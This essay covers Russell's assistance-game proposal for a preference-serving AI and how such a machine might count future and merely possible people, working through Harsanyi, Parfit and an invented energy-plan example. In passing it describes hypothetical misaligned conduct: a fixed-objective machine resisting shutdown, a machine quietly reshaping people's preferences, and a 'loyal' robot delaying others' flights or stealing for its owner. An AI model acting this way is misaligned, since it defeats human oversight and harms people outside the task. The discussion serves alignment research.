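# How an AI that serves human preferences should count future and merely possible people

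## The preference-serving assistant and the people its choices affect

Some AI researchers propose machines that have no goals of their own and work only to satisfy human preferences. The best-known proposal comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has developed it with colleagues since the mid-2010s. Most of the discussion is about people who are alive when the machine acts. It covers how the machine can find out what they want and how it should weigh one person's wishes against another's.

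A capable machine would also affect people who are not alive yet. Energy, housing and climate policies change when couples meet and whether they have children, so a machine that advises on such policies affects who is born, how many people there are and what they grow up to want. Its designer has to decide whether and how to count those people's preferences. Population ethics, the branch of philosophy that deals with such decisions, has no agreed answer.

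### Russell's three principles

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, sets his proposal against what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. People are bad at writing objectives down. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and he got exactly that, dinner included. A machine that treats its objective as certain also has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. Russell would replace the standard model with three principles:

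1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its evidence about them comes, in the end, from human behaviour.

The uncertainty is meant to make the machine safe, and Russell shows how with a small calculation. A robot could book a hotel for its owner, Harriet, but does not know how much she would like it. Any value between −40 and +60 is equally likely, so booking at once is worth +10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. The robot can also describe the plan and wait. There is a 40 per cent chance that the hotel's value to Harriet is negative, in which case she vetoes it and the result is 0. Otherwise she lets the robot go ahead, which yields +30 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, more than booking at once. A machine that is unsure what people want thus has a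 reason to leave them a veto, provided they are around to use it.

Russell explains what counts as a preference by asking you to imagine watching two films, each showing a future life you might lead in enough detail to amount to living it. You could then say which life you prefer, or that you don't mind. Preferences in this sense cover everything a person might care about, including other people's lives, however far into the future. Russell imagines machines that keep a separate preference model for each of the billions of people on Earth, and he does not want to install one ideal set of values.

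In a later essay, *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes preferences more technically, as rankings of "lotteries over complete futures". A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Including probabilities lets preferences have strengths as well as an order. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose ranking of lotteries obeys a few consistency axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of some number, which economists call utility. If a person is indifferent between a middling future for certain and a fair coin toss between a good future and a bad one, the middling future's utility is halfway between the other two. The unit and zero of the utility scale are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

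The film test assumes a viewer whose tastes are already formed. Russell knows that this leaves people out, and he lists how to treat the unborn among the unfinished parts of his scheme.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already given the idea a mathematical form, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. It has two players, a human and a robot, and the following parts:

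- a set of states the world can be in;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state once both players have acted;
- a set of possible values for a hidden parameter θ, which encodes the human's preferences;
- a reward function R, which turns a state, a pair of actions and a value of θ into a number;
- a starting distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of first state and θ;
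- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

Before the first move, chance picks a state and a value of θ. The human sees θ and the robot does not. At each step both players observe the state, act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. Both want to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

R(s₀, a₀; θ) + γR(s₁, a₁; θ) + γ²R(s₂, a₂; θ) + …

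Here s is the state and a is the pair of actions at each step. Because the robot's payoff is the human's reward, the robot gains by learning θ and the human gains by teaching θ to the robot.

A toy example about office supplies shows how a human can teach a robot her preferences. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees her choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52 and she is working alone, she should make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But in the equilibrium that Russell works out, the robot responds to two paperclips by making 90 more, and to one of each by making 50 of each. The total is then worth 92θ if she makes two paperclips and 51 if she makes one of each, so she should make two paperclips only if θ is above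 51/92, or about 0.554. At 0.52, making one of each loses her 0.04 on her own move but signals that she is nearly indifferent, and she ends up with 51 instead of 47.84.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can play optimally while tracking only the current state and its own probabilities for θ, the reward parameters. That makes the game much easier to solve than most problems in which two players hold different information. The proof depends on θ being the only private information and on θ not changing. The game's definition describes the reward parameters as "static", and its transition rule changes the state of the world but not θ.

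So the model fixes the human and the human's preferences before the robot acts. A modeller could make the number of living people part of the state, and the robot's actions could then raise or lower that number, but they could not add a second human player or a second θ. Anyone born during the game would only be part of the state, and would matter exactly as much as the existing human cared about them.

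Research on assistance games has mostly addressed other problems. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes most earlier experiments as small, with around ten or fewer reward parameters, simple grid worlds and goals such as collecting lemons. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) presents efficient methods for a human and an assistant to learn to work together over many rounds, with a guarantee measured against about 63 per cent of what the best joint policy would have earned in hindsight. Its model still has two agents with one common objective.

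Treating θ as static is an idealisation even with one human, because people's preferences change over their lives. Russell asks whether the machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two. He also notes that a machine might quietly mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. The difficulty is greatest with newborns, because they have hardly any of an adult's preferences.

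### From one human to many

A machine that serves several people has several sets of preferences to serve, and they conflict. Russell turns here to a theorem from the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Utilitarians had long held that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being. Harsanyi gave an argument for adding up well-being, which even Mill and Sidgwick had taken for granted, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*.

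The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem for a finite group of people and a finite set of outcomes. It has three conditions:

- Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking, the one a machine acting for the whole group would use, obeys them too.
- If everyone finds lottery A at least as good as lottery B, the overall ranking puts A at least as high as B. If someone also finds A strictly better, it puts A strictly higher. (Economists call this a Pareto condition.)

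Given these, the overall value of an outcome x must take the form

W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x),

where uᵢ is person i's utility and every weight wᵢ is positive.

Under the Pareto condition, if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the overall ranking ranks them equally. The overall value of a lottery can therefore depend only on the list of people's expected utilities. If two lotteries are mixed, with probability p of getting the first and 1 − p of getting the second, everyone's expected utility mixes in the same proportion, and the overall value must too. A formula with that property is a weighted sum, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. Adding up the square roots of utilities, for example, would not give a formula with that property.

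Egalitarians have a reason to object. Suppose one plan gives each of two people a utility of 5, while another tosses a coin to decide which of them gets 10 and which gets 0. Both people expect 5 either way, so the theorem's conditions rank the two plans equally overall, but an egalitarian prefers the first because it is sure to leave them equal. Greaves's article addresses a separate dispute about whether such utilities measure well-being at all. That dispute matters less here because the stated objective of Russell's machine is to satisfy preferences.

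The theorem also leaves the weights open. Harsanyi argued separately that an impartial agent should give everyone the same weight, which makes sense only if different people's utilities are on a common scale. Russell thinks people's utilities can be roughly compared. He also adds a condition Harsanyi left unstated, which is that everyone must start with the same beliefs about the world. Otherwise the weights have to shift over time towards the people whose predictions come true.

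The most important condition for the present subject is that the population is "assumed fixed", which Greaves mentions in half a sentence. The Pareto condition needs every person in the group to rank every outcome, and it is unclear how somebody would rank an outcome in which they never exist. Adding 5 to each person's utility also leaves the ranking unchanged when every outcome contains the same n people, because each total rises by 5n, but it can reverse the ranking when one outcome contains more people than another. Harsanyi was aware of this limit. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), he treats the sum and the average of people's utilities as interchangeable for most purposes "other than analysing population policies".

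Russell's scheme belongs to a wider family. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call it the preferentist approach, and break it down into four theses:

- Human behaviour comes close to maximising the satisfaction of preferences.
- Rational agency consists in maximising expected utility.
- A machine aligned with one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
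- A machine aligned with many people should maximise the satisfaction of their preferences in aggregate.

They say most approaches to alignment assume at least two of these. Their examples are inverse reinforcement learning, for which they cite the 2016 assistance-game paper, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. So the question of whose preferences to aggregate applies to many approaches besides Russell's.

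Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the approach. They object, among other things, that it treats preferences as static and that nobody has said clearly what alignment with a person means once that person's preferences change. They would align each AI system with standards suited to its role, which "all relevant stakeholders" would negotiate. That may well be a better way to run a chatbot, but the problem of future people remains, because somebody still has to decide who the relevant stakeholders are, and people who do not exist yet cannot take part in the negotiation.

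### Present, future and merely possible people

Present people are alive when the machine decides. Future people are not yet born but will exist. Merely possible people would have existed if the machine had chosen differently, but never will. Whether someone is a future person or a merely possible one can depend on the machine's choice.

The philosopher Derek Parfit showed how easily a choice can change who exists. He imagined a society choosing between two energy policies, the riskier of which brings a slightly higher standard of living over the next two centuries. That difference changes the details of people's lives, including whom they marry. After two centuries, the people alive under one policy are not those who would have been alive under the other.

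Parfit sorted choices by asking whether the same people would exist whichever option is taken and, if not, whether the same number would:

- In a same-people choice, every option leads to exactly the same people. Harriet's hotel booking is one, near enough.
- In a same-number choice, the options lead to different people but equally many of them.
- In a different-number choice, the options lead to different numbers of people.

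Harsanyi's theorem covers same-people choices only.

From here on, I use a small example with invented numbers. An assistant has to recommend one of three energy plans to a community of 10 people. Deplete uses up the community's resources, giving the present people a utility of 10 each and the 10 people who come after them 4 each. Conserve gives the present people 9 each, and 10 different people follow at 8 each. Grow also gives the present people 9 each, but 30 people follow at 3 each. Nobody born under one plan would be born under another. For simplicity, all utilities are on a common scale, and people care only about their own lives.

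| Plan | Present people | People born later | Sum over present people | Sum over everyone | Average over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deplete | 10 at 10 | 10 at 4 | **100** | 140 | 7 |
| Conserve | 10 at 9 | 10 at 8 | 90 | 170 | **8.5** |
| Grow | 10 at 9 | 30 at 3 | 90 | **180** | 4.5 |

Choosing between Deplete and Conserve is a same-number choice, and choosing between Grow and either of them is a different-number choice. If the assistant recommends Conserve and the community follows the advice, Conserve's 10 people at 8 are future people, while Deplete's 10 and Grow's 30 are merely possible.

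An assistant that adds up the utilities of present people recommends Deplete. It rates Conserve and Grow equally, at 90, although Conserve is followed by 10 people with a utility of 8 each and Grow by 30 people with a utility of 3 each. An assistant that adds up everyone's utility recommends Grow, and one that takes the average recommends Conserve. The example gives the assistant every utility in advance, so it has nothing to learn from watching how people behave, and its recommendation depends only on which column its designer told it to maximise.

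## What Russell says about people not yet born

Russell does not choose between those columns. *Human Compatible* (2019) has no section on people who do not exist yet, so a reader has to piece his view together from a few pages in two chapters and some endnotes, and these passages are not quite consistent.

Russell introduces the first principle on page 173, where he writes that preferences extend "arbitrarily far into the future". A person alive today can want something for the year 2200, and the machine should take that wish into account. He adds that a beneficial machine must be beneficial to humans "rather than to, say, cockroaches". He calls this a recipient-specific notion of benefit, but it does not specify which humans are the recipients.

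On page 174, Russell proposes, for the time being, that the machine treat everyone equally. He warns that this needs many refinements, and that perhaps the most important concerns "the possibly vast number of people not yet born". He asks how the machine should take their preferences into account, and seems to assume that it should. He also writes as if the number of unborn people were fixed and the machine might just not know it. But the machine's advice helps determine that number, which in the energy example is 10 under Deplete or Conserve and 30 under Grow. "People not yet born" therefore conflates future people with merely possible people.

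Russell promises on the same page to return to trade-offs between people. He does so in chapter 9, but there he treats his earlier question about the unborn as a question about population size.

### How many people there should be

Russell thinks AI researchers should follow the philosophical debates about utilitarianism closely, and he picks out two that matter most for machines serving many people (p. 222). The first is about how to compare different people's utilities. He suspects that people's scales differ, though typically not by very large factors, and that machines could learn about the differences by observation (p. 224). The second is about how to compare populations of different sizes, and he offers no answer to it.

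Russell begins with Thanos, the villain of the film *Avengers: Infinity War*, who believes that halving the population would make everyone left more than twice as happy. Russell calls this naive. The arithmetic works if the belief is true, since ten people with a happiness of 10 total 100 and five people with a happiness of 21 total 105. He then cites the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who concluded in 1874 that the right population is the one with the greatest total happiness, "in apparent agreement with Thanos". Finally, he presents Parfit's argument that, by utilitarian principles, a population twice as large but very slightly less happy would always be an improvement. Repeating that step leads to a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, which philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion.

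For a machine that satisfies preferences, Thanos and Sidgwick face different questions, though Russell presents them as facing the same one. Thanos gets rid of people who already exist and who presumably want to go on living. A population can also shrink because fewer children are born, and then nobody loses a life they had. If the machine counted only present people's preferences, these would weigh strongly against Thanos's plan, but they would weigh against halving the birth rate only if those people minded.

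The book's formula doesn't settle the matter either. Russell describes utilitarianism as maximising the sum of everyone's utilities on page 219, and Harsanyi's result as maximising the average on page 220. The two always give the same answer when the population is fixed, but in the energy example the plan with the highest sum is not the plan with the highest average.

Russell says "we are missing some fundamental axioms" for choices between populations of different sizes and happiness levels (p. 225). He has in mind something like the consistency axioms that yield a utility scale for one person. Such axioms would be welcome, but they may not solve the problem. His endnote here cites a paper by Peter Eckersley with "impossibility" in its title. An impossibility theorem in this field is a proof that no ranking of populations can meet every condition on some list of attractive ones. If that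 is the obstacle, adding an axiom will not remove it, and somebody has to give up one of the conditions.

Russell wants the problem solved because he expects it to come up in practice. China adopted its one-child policy in 1979, and he thinks people will quite likely ask AI systems for help with climate change, where the solutions may involve limiting or even reducing the population. But if larger populations turn out to be better, he argues, humanity should work much harder on leaving Earth. He fears that a machine's calculations could lead to the Repugnant Conclusion or to the opposite extreme, a tiny population of optimally happy people.

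Russell says the debate matters when decisions affect who will exist, but he then discusses only how many people will exist. The choice between Deplete and Conserve affects who will exist but not how many, since 10 people follow either way. Russell does not say how a machine should compare those two groups.

Russell ends by discussing moral uncertainty, or not knowing which moral theory is right (pp. 225–226). Some philosophers would give each theory a probability and choose the action with the highest expected moral value. Russell doubts that such probabilities make sense, and gives the example of the probability that Thanos is exactly right. Even if they do make sense, he argues, the theories lead to very different choices. People must therefore work out which theory avoids unacceptable consequences before they make such momentous decisions "or entrust them to machines".

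This position is stricter than the one he takes earlier in the book. On page 178 he says that his machines do not need ethics of their own, because a machine could resolve most moral dilemmas wrongly without catastrophe. He also says that the survival of the human race is not a dilemma at all, though an endnote mentions anti-natalists, who think it wrong to have children and would disagree. Population size is a dilemma in his sense, with good arguments on both sides, but a powerful machine that got it wrong could do enormous damage. His earlier claim covers only "most" dilemmas, and by page 226 he evidently treats population size as an exception.

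### The living and the unborn

The passage hardest to reconcile with page 174 comes near the end of chapter 9, where Russell discusses how moral standards change. He argues that nobody sensible today would want machines to enforce the preferences of second-century Rome, with its slavery and gladiators, and that later generations may find present attitudes to animals just as repulsive. Machines must therefore be able to adapt as standards change. Russell says his principles allow this because they require machines to implement "the current preferences of current humans" (p. 241) rather than those of designers who may be long dead.

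Taken literally, this excludes everyone who has not been born. The assistant in the energy example would add up the utilities of present people and recommend Deplete. Russell asks on page 174 how to take the preferences of the unborn into account, but page 241 implies that the machine should ignore them.

On page 241 Russell was contrasting the living with the dead, and he probably did not mean to answer that question. "Current" most naturally refers to the people alive when the machine is running, so a machine running in 2099 would serve the people of 2099. An endnote to the passage (p. 320) supports this reading. Russell imagines there that the people of 2019 want to build their own preferences into machines permanently, which he compares to writing a constitution that forbids amendments. He thinks the people of 2099 should be able to override those preferences if they decide to after suitable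 deliberation, because "it is they and their descendants who have to live with the consequences".

On this reading, the assistant serves each generation in turn, but some people's turn comes only after decisions that harm them have been made. Suppose the assistant serves the 10 present people and recommends Deplete. A generation later it serves the next 10 people just as faithfully, but the best it can do with what is left is 4 each. They can change the machine's instructions, but they can't restore the resources. Russell would let the people of 2099 overrule their predecessors because they must live with the consequences. Although he doesn't draw this conclusion, that is just as good a reason to count them when the earlier decision is made.

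The two pages can be reconciled if living people have preferences about the far future. The machine would still serve only the living, but the unborn could count because the living care about them. Russell proposes this for animals, in the paragraph after his remark about the unborn, but not for future people.

### Whether his treatment of animals carries over

Russell calls the treatment of animals a "related question" (p. 174). He says human preferences already cover the well-being of animals and the benefits people get from having them around. He argues that if machines also had to give weight to animals' own preferences, people would be building machines that give animals more weight than people themselves do, which he finds hard to defend. He thinks much of the harm people do to animals comes from short-sightedness, which machines could help correct. He adds that the machines will adapt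 if people come to care more about animals.

In an endnote (p. 314), Russell considers putting animals directly into the machine's objective. If their weights match how much people care about them, he says, the machine will behave exactly as it would have anyway. If every animal gets the same weight as a human, the result is catastrophe, because Antarctic krill outnumber people by fifty thousand to one.

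He defended this position in a 2020 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*. He said that people probably give animals too little moral weight, though this is changing, and that concern for animals isn't real unless it costs something, such as paying $22 for a dozen eggs. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested a machine that tries to find out what is morally right instead of what humans prefer. Russell answered that he does not believe in an objective moral truth, and that if there were one, there would be little reason to expect humans to like the result of optimising it. He also distinguished what people do from what they prefer. People are damaging the climate, he said, but they do not prefer an Earth that is mostly uninhabitable "for the next few centuries". That preference concerns a time when the people who hold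 it will be dead, so it comes close to extending his account of animals to future people.

The energy example shows what that extension would do. So far, the people in it have cared only about their own lives. In Russell's formula for altruism (p. 228), Alice's utility is her own well-being plus a "caring factor" times Bob's. Suppose each of the 10 present people applies a caring factor of c to everyone born later. The assistant still adds up only present people's utilities, but each utility now includes c times the total well-being of everyone born later.

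| Caring factor c | Deplete | Conserve | Grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **100** | 90 | 90 |
| 0.01 | **104** | 98 | 99 |
| 0.03 | 112 | 114 | **117** |
| 0.1 | 140 | 170 | **180** |

With a caring factor of 0.1, the 10 present people together give each later person as much weight as one of themselves, so the totals are the same as if the assistant had counted everyone equally. This is the equivalence in Russell's endnote. Below 0.02, the assistant recommends Deplete. The recommendation also depends on the form the concern takes. If present people cared about the average later life instead of the total, with a factor of 0.5, the sums would be 120, 130 and 105, and the assistant would recommend Conserve. Present people's concern for future people is therefore enough to settle what the assistant recommends, including on population size, but the recommendation depends entirely on what present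 people happen to want.

Russell accepts that for animals, but it is harder to accept for future people. The first principle covers only human preferences, which excludes krill and cockroaches by definition, but someone born in 2100 will be as human as anyone alive now and will have the same kind of preferences.

Russell also refuses to let one person's goodwill determine how much other living people count. On pages 215–217 he considers a "loyal" robot that serves only its owner, Harriet. When a meeting clashes with her anniversary dinner, the robot delays the plane of the person she is due to meet. If Harriet is considerate, she will not want this and the robot will not do it. If she cares nothing for others, it might steal for her. Russell concludes that a loyal machine is hard to make work unless it also considers the preferences of other humans. Similarly, a machine that serves only the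 living will treat later generations well only if the living are considerate.

A defender of the indirect approach could repeat Russell's argument about animals and ask why present people would build a machine that cares more about their descendants than they do. That is a fair point about incentives, and Russell faces a similar problem with living people. He imagines a robot that leaves its hungry owner without dinner because people in Somalia need help more urgently (p. 226). He says nobody would buy it, and he suggests giving robots some extra loyalty to their owners or having society compensate the owners, but not that people in Somalia should count only as much as the owner cares about them.

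Russell fears that krill would outweigh humans if they counted equally, and a "possibly vast number" of unborn people could outweigh the living in the same way. He has a better answer for animals than for people. On page 223 he discusses the utility monster, Robert Nozick's imaginary person whose pleasures and pains are many times more intense than anyone else's, and remarks that humans are in a sense utility monsters compared with rats and bacteria. A rat's preferences could then count directly and still weigh little. He can't say this of future humans, because he thinks human scales of pleasure and pain don't differ by very large factors. If future people's preferences count directly, each person counts about as much as someone alive today.

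### His later statements

Russell's later statements about the scheme do not resolve the tension. The 2022 essay in which he describes preferences over "complete futures" does not mention people not yet born. He lists three difficulties in serving more than one person: evil preferences, the wish to be better off than others, and the comparison of different people's preferences. He leaves out population size, which he had treated in 2019 as one of the two most important debates. When he asks about the human of 2022 and the human of 2035, he means one person at two ages.

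In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels quotes a reply Russell sent to *Noema* magazine about the variety of human values. Russell describes a simple utilitarian AI that maximises the sum of utilities "for the whole of humanity". That phrase could include later generations, but he doesn't say so, and his examples are Chinese and American people whose values conflict.

In *AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Russell (2024) again raises changing preferences and the presence of many humans as open problems, and again says nothing about the unborn or population size. He disagrees with people who would like AI systems to replace humanity, and tells the audience "we could take a vote on that". The remark sounds half joking, but only living people could vote on whether there should be any future people, which is the largest population question.

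A participant in an online forum, who had discussed the issue with Russell once, got the impression that he would have machines learn people's preferences about how moral deliberation should go and then carry it out themselves, rather than learn people's views on population ethics directly. The participant warned that this might be a misunderstanding. The account fits the endnote about 2099, where Russell lets later people override earlier ones "after suitable deliberation". It fits less well with page 226, where he wants the moral question resolved before machines receive such decisions. Living people would still decide how much the unborn count by choosing the method of deliberation, since machines could learn that method only from people who already exist.

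## Decide whose preferences the objective includes

If a machine learns how to deliberate from living people, its designer has already privileged them. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers cannot avoid such decisions. A machine that acts on a group's combined views needs rules for whose views to include, which Baum calls standing, and for how to measure and combine those views. It can't settle standing by asking the group, because someone has to choose whom it asks. Groups do admit new members, but through a procedure that existing members run. Women in the United States first got the vote when men voted to give it to them, but those women could at least march and petition for it, which people who do not exist yet cannot do.

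An assistant whose advice affects who is born could use any of four lists:

- present people only;
- everyone who will exist whatever the assistant recommends, which adds people whose births the choice cannot affect, such as babies due next week;
- everyone who will actually exist, which means present people and future people;
- everyone who might exist, which adds merely possible people.

In the energy example, nobody born under one plan would be born under another, so only the 10 present people will exist whatever happens. If the assistant adds up utilities, and scores a person as 0 in any plan that leaves them out, the lists give these totals:

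| Who is on the list | Deplete | Conserve | Grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present people | **100** | 90 | 90 |
| People who will exist whatever happens | **100** | 90 | 90 |
| People who will actually exist | depends on the choice | depends on the choice | depends on the choice |
| Everyone who might exist | 140 | 170 | **180** |

(Whether absence can have a score at all is a question for a later section.)

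### Starting with the living

Counting only present people follows democratic practice. The economist Stephen Marglin, whom Baum quotes, took it as axiomatic in 1963 that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of people who are "presently members of the body politic". This approach also suits a machine that learns from behaviour, since future people have no behaviour to observe yet. But Baum treats how to measure future people's values as a separate question from whether to count them. Similarly, a doctor who can't ask an unconscious patient what she wants still has a duty to care for her.

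In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed that a superintelligent machine should at first act on the "coherent extrapolated volition" of humankind, roughly what people would want if they were as smart as the machine. He appealed to fairness, writing that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". Including everyone alive is an obvious way to avoid giving programmers a larger vote, and living people who thought for longer might choose to include others too. Baum notes, though, that such proposals often leave it unclear which humans they cover. The fairness argument is also hard to limit to the living, because someone born in 2100 could object that the people of 2026 did not deserve a larger vote than hers.

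Baum worries most that nobody will represent future generations. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, and leaving children out might do little harm as long as the objective includes their parents' preferences, because parents invest heavily in their children. But people typically care less about future generations than about the present one. Baum gives the example of self-driving cars, whose energy use per mile varied by 13 per cent in one study depending on how they were programmed to drive. A car that learns its default style from its passengers may drive fast and pollute more, which harms everyone outside the car. Earth should stay habitable for a few billion years, so the people affected could vastly outnumber those alive today.

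### People whose births the choice cannot affect

Including people who will exist whatever happens seems like a safe improvement to the objective. A baby due next week will live under whichever energy plan the community picks, and that choice can make the baby better or worse off. Everyone included exists in every outcome, as Harsanyi's theorem requires, so the assistant can add up their utilities without asking what it would mean for someone to prefer never existing.

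Unfortunately, the list gets shorter as the assistant's influence grows. A hotel booking changes hardly any of the people who will be born, while an energy policy, on Parfit's account, eventually changes all of them. The list also depends on which options are available, so adding an option can change which of the others the assistant recommends. Suppose that three of the 10 people born under Deplete would also be born under Conserve. In a choice between those two plans, the assistant counts the three, and Conserve wins by 114 to 112. If somebody then proposes Grow, under which none of the three would be born, they drop off the list. The totals return to 90 for Conserve and 100 for Deplete, and the assistant recommends Deplete. A company that wanted Deplete could therefore get it by proposing a third plan that nobody intended to follow.

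### How far living people's concern reaches

A designer who counts only the living can reply that the living care about future people. In a footnote to *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) accepts that this concern gives future people some protection. But he expects the protection to weaken for people in the more distant future, and would prefer that designers count future people because they have value in themselves.

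The energy example shows how much concern is enough. If each of the 10 present people has a caring factor of c for everyone born later, the assistant's totals are:

- Deplete: 100 + 400c
- Conserve: 90 + 800c
- Grow: 90 + 900c

Grow beats both other policies once c exceeds 0.02, while Conserve doesn't beat Deplete until c exceeds 0.025. As c rises, the recommendation therefore changes directly from Deplete to Grow. If present people care instead about the average later life, with a factor of a, the totals are 100 + 40a for Deplete, 90 + 80a for Conserve and 90 + 30a for Grow. Conserve then wins once a exceeds 0.25, and Grow never wins.

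A factor of 0.02 requires little concern for later people. A present person with that factor would give up one unit of utility to provide later people with 50 between them. One person with a factor just above 0.2 would tip the balance to Grow even if the other nine were indifferent, because the assistant includes each person's concern in its total.

When people care about the total, the factor that Grow needs also depends on the size of the population. If both generations were a thousand times larger, a thousand times as many people would care about a thousand times as many, and Grow would need a factor of only 0.00002. With the world's present population, almost any concern for the total would be enough. The threshold for caring about the average stays at 0.25 at any population size. A designer who relies on the goodwill of living people therefore needs to know whether they care about the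 total or the average, as well as how much they care.

To illustrate Gabriel's point about distance, suppose that in the community of 10, c is 0.1 for people born one generation from now and halves with each generation after that. The assistant rejects Deplete if the people affected belong to the third generation, where c is 0.025, but recommends it if they belong to the fourth, where c is 0.0125. The protection would end after about a century, which is soon for a decision about the climate or nuclear waste.

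### What people say they want for future lives

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments, with 5,776 participants, on how people judge populations of different sizes and levels of happiness. In one, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neutral, then rated how adding one person would change it, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning no change. The average rating was 5.06 for adding an extremely happy person and 3.08 for adding an extremely unhappy one, about equally far from the midpoint. On average, then, these participants regarded creating a happy person as good rather than neutral, and an assistant that learned from them would give some weight to people who might never exist.

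How much weight people give to adding a happy person is harder to say. In a follow-up with 369 participants, the addition scored 5.64 if the world was empty but 4.74 if it already held 10 billion neutral people. Someone who cares about total happiness should value the addition equally in both cases, while someone who cares about average happiness should value it far more in the empty world, where the newcomer's happiness is the average.

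Another experiment asked 789 people to choose between civilisations that were equally happy but differed tenfold in size. Participants had to assume no overcrowding or shortage of resources. On a scale where 7 meant a strong preference for the larger civilisation, the choice between 10,000 and 1,000 people scored 5.12, and the choice between 10 million and one million scored 4.33. The choice between ten billion and one billion scored 3.71, a slight preference for the smaller. The median participant put the ideal size of a happy civilisation at 1.5 million people, fewer than many cities have now. An assistant that took this answer literally would aim for a world population of that size.

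Across the experiments, participants valued both a higher total and a higher average. They even thought it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if doing so raised the average. When Caviola and colleagues prompted them to reflect, their preference for the higher total grew stronger. This is awkward for the designer because the assistant's recommendation might depend on whether it asked people to reflect first. In the energy example, concern for the total can lead to Grow, while concern for the average can lead to Conserve.

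Answers also vary with the wording of the question. In one of the experiments, 278 participants accepted that the happiness and suffering in a population were equally intense, and said on average that about 62 per cent of its people had to be happy for the population to be good overall, which is fewer than two happy people for each unhappy one. *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, an article from an advocacy group called the Center for Reducing Suffering, describes a survey that asked when people would press a button to create a new world. Respondents wanted roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one. In a 2019 study by the economist Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues describe, participants considered a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75 per cent thought the child's happiness and suffering were both morally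 relevant, and only 15 per cent thought that suffering alone was.

None of these experiments measures c. Participants rated imaginary worlds without having to give anything up, and Russell has said that concern for animals isn't real unless it involves some sacrifice. The same test seems fair for concern about people who don't exist yet. To estimate c, a researcher would have to find out what people will give up, for instance by paying higher taxes or energy bills, and for whom.

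### When to launch a superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked through a case in which the choice of list matters a great deal. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to launch an AI far more capable than any human, given that the launch might kill everyone. He counts only the interests of people who already exist. Without such an AI, he assumes, they have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching at once is better for them than never launching when

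(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever x is below about 97 per cent.

The more realistic question is how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year and people discount future years of life at 3 per cent a year, the best delay in Bostrom's model is 2.6 years when the risk starts at 20 per cent and 11.3 years when it starts at 50 per cent. In a 2003 paper, he considered all the people who might ever live and concluded that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

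A rough calculation, without discounting, shows how much it matters whose preferences are included. In the 2026 model, about one present person in 40 dies during each year of waiting. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, a year's delay is good for present people only if it lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. But the objective might also include 100 later people for each present person. Each would live for 1,400 years if the launch succeeded, whether this year or next, and would never be born if it failed. The delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk by only 0.02 points. Adding only those later people who will exist whatever happens would not produce this result, because no later birth is certain if everyone might die.

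In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls the narrow list one possible component of a more plausible view, but he does not endorse it. Jan Kulveit objected there that even existing people want more than long and pleasant lives. For example, they want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He thinks that concern for one's children favours a later launch, while concern for one's parents favours an earlier one. He left the wish for human survival to future work.

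Kulveit's objection matters more for Russell's machine than for Bostrom's paper. Bostrom's model mostly counts years of life, adjusted for quality, whereas Russell's machine would count any preference, including a living person's wish that humanity continue. The machine could therefore recommend a longer delay than Bostrom's model does, even if it counted only present people's preferences. How much longer would again depend on how strongly those people wanted humanity to continue.

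Participants in the discussion disagreed about how much people care about future generations. One pointed to falling birth rates, weak action on climate change and a survey in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Another answered that governments plan nuclear waste storage for hundreds of years, and that practically any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive would otherwise live happily. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on the present population, and may even be making future generations worse off on balance by leaving them large debts. These observations are compatible, because people may care a good deal about whether humanity has a future but rather little about how rich that future is.

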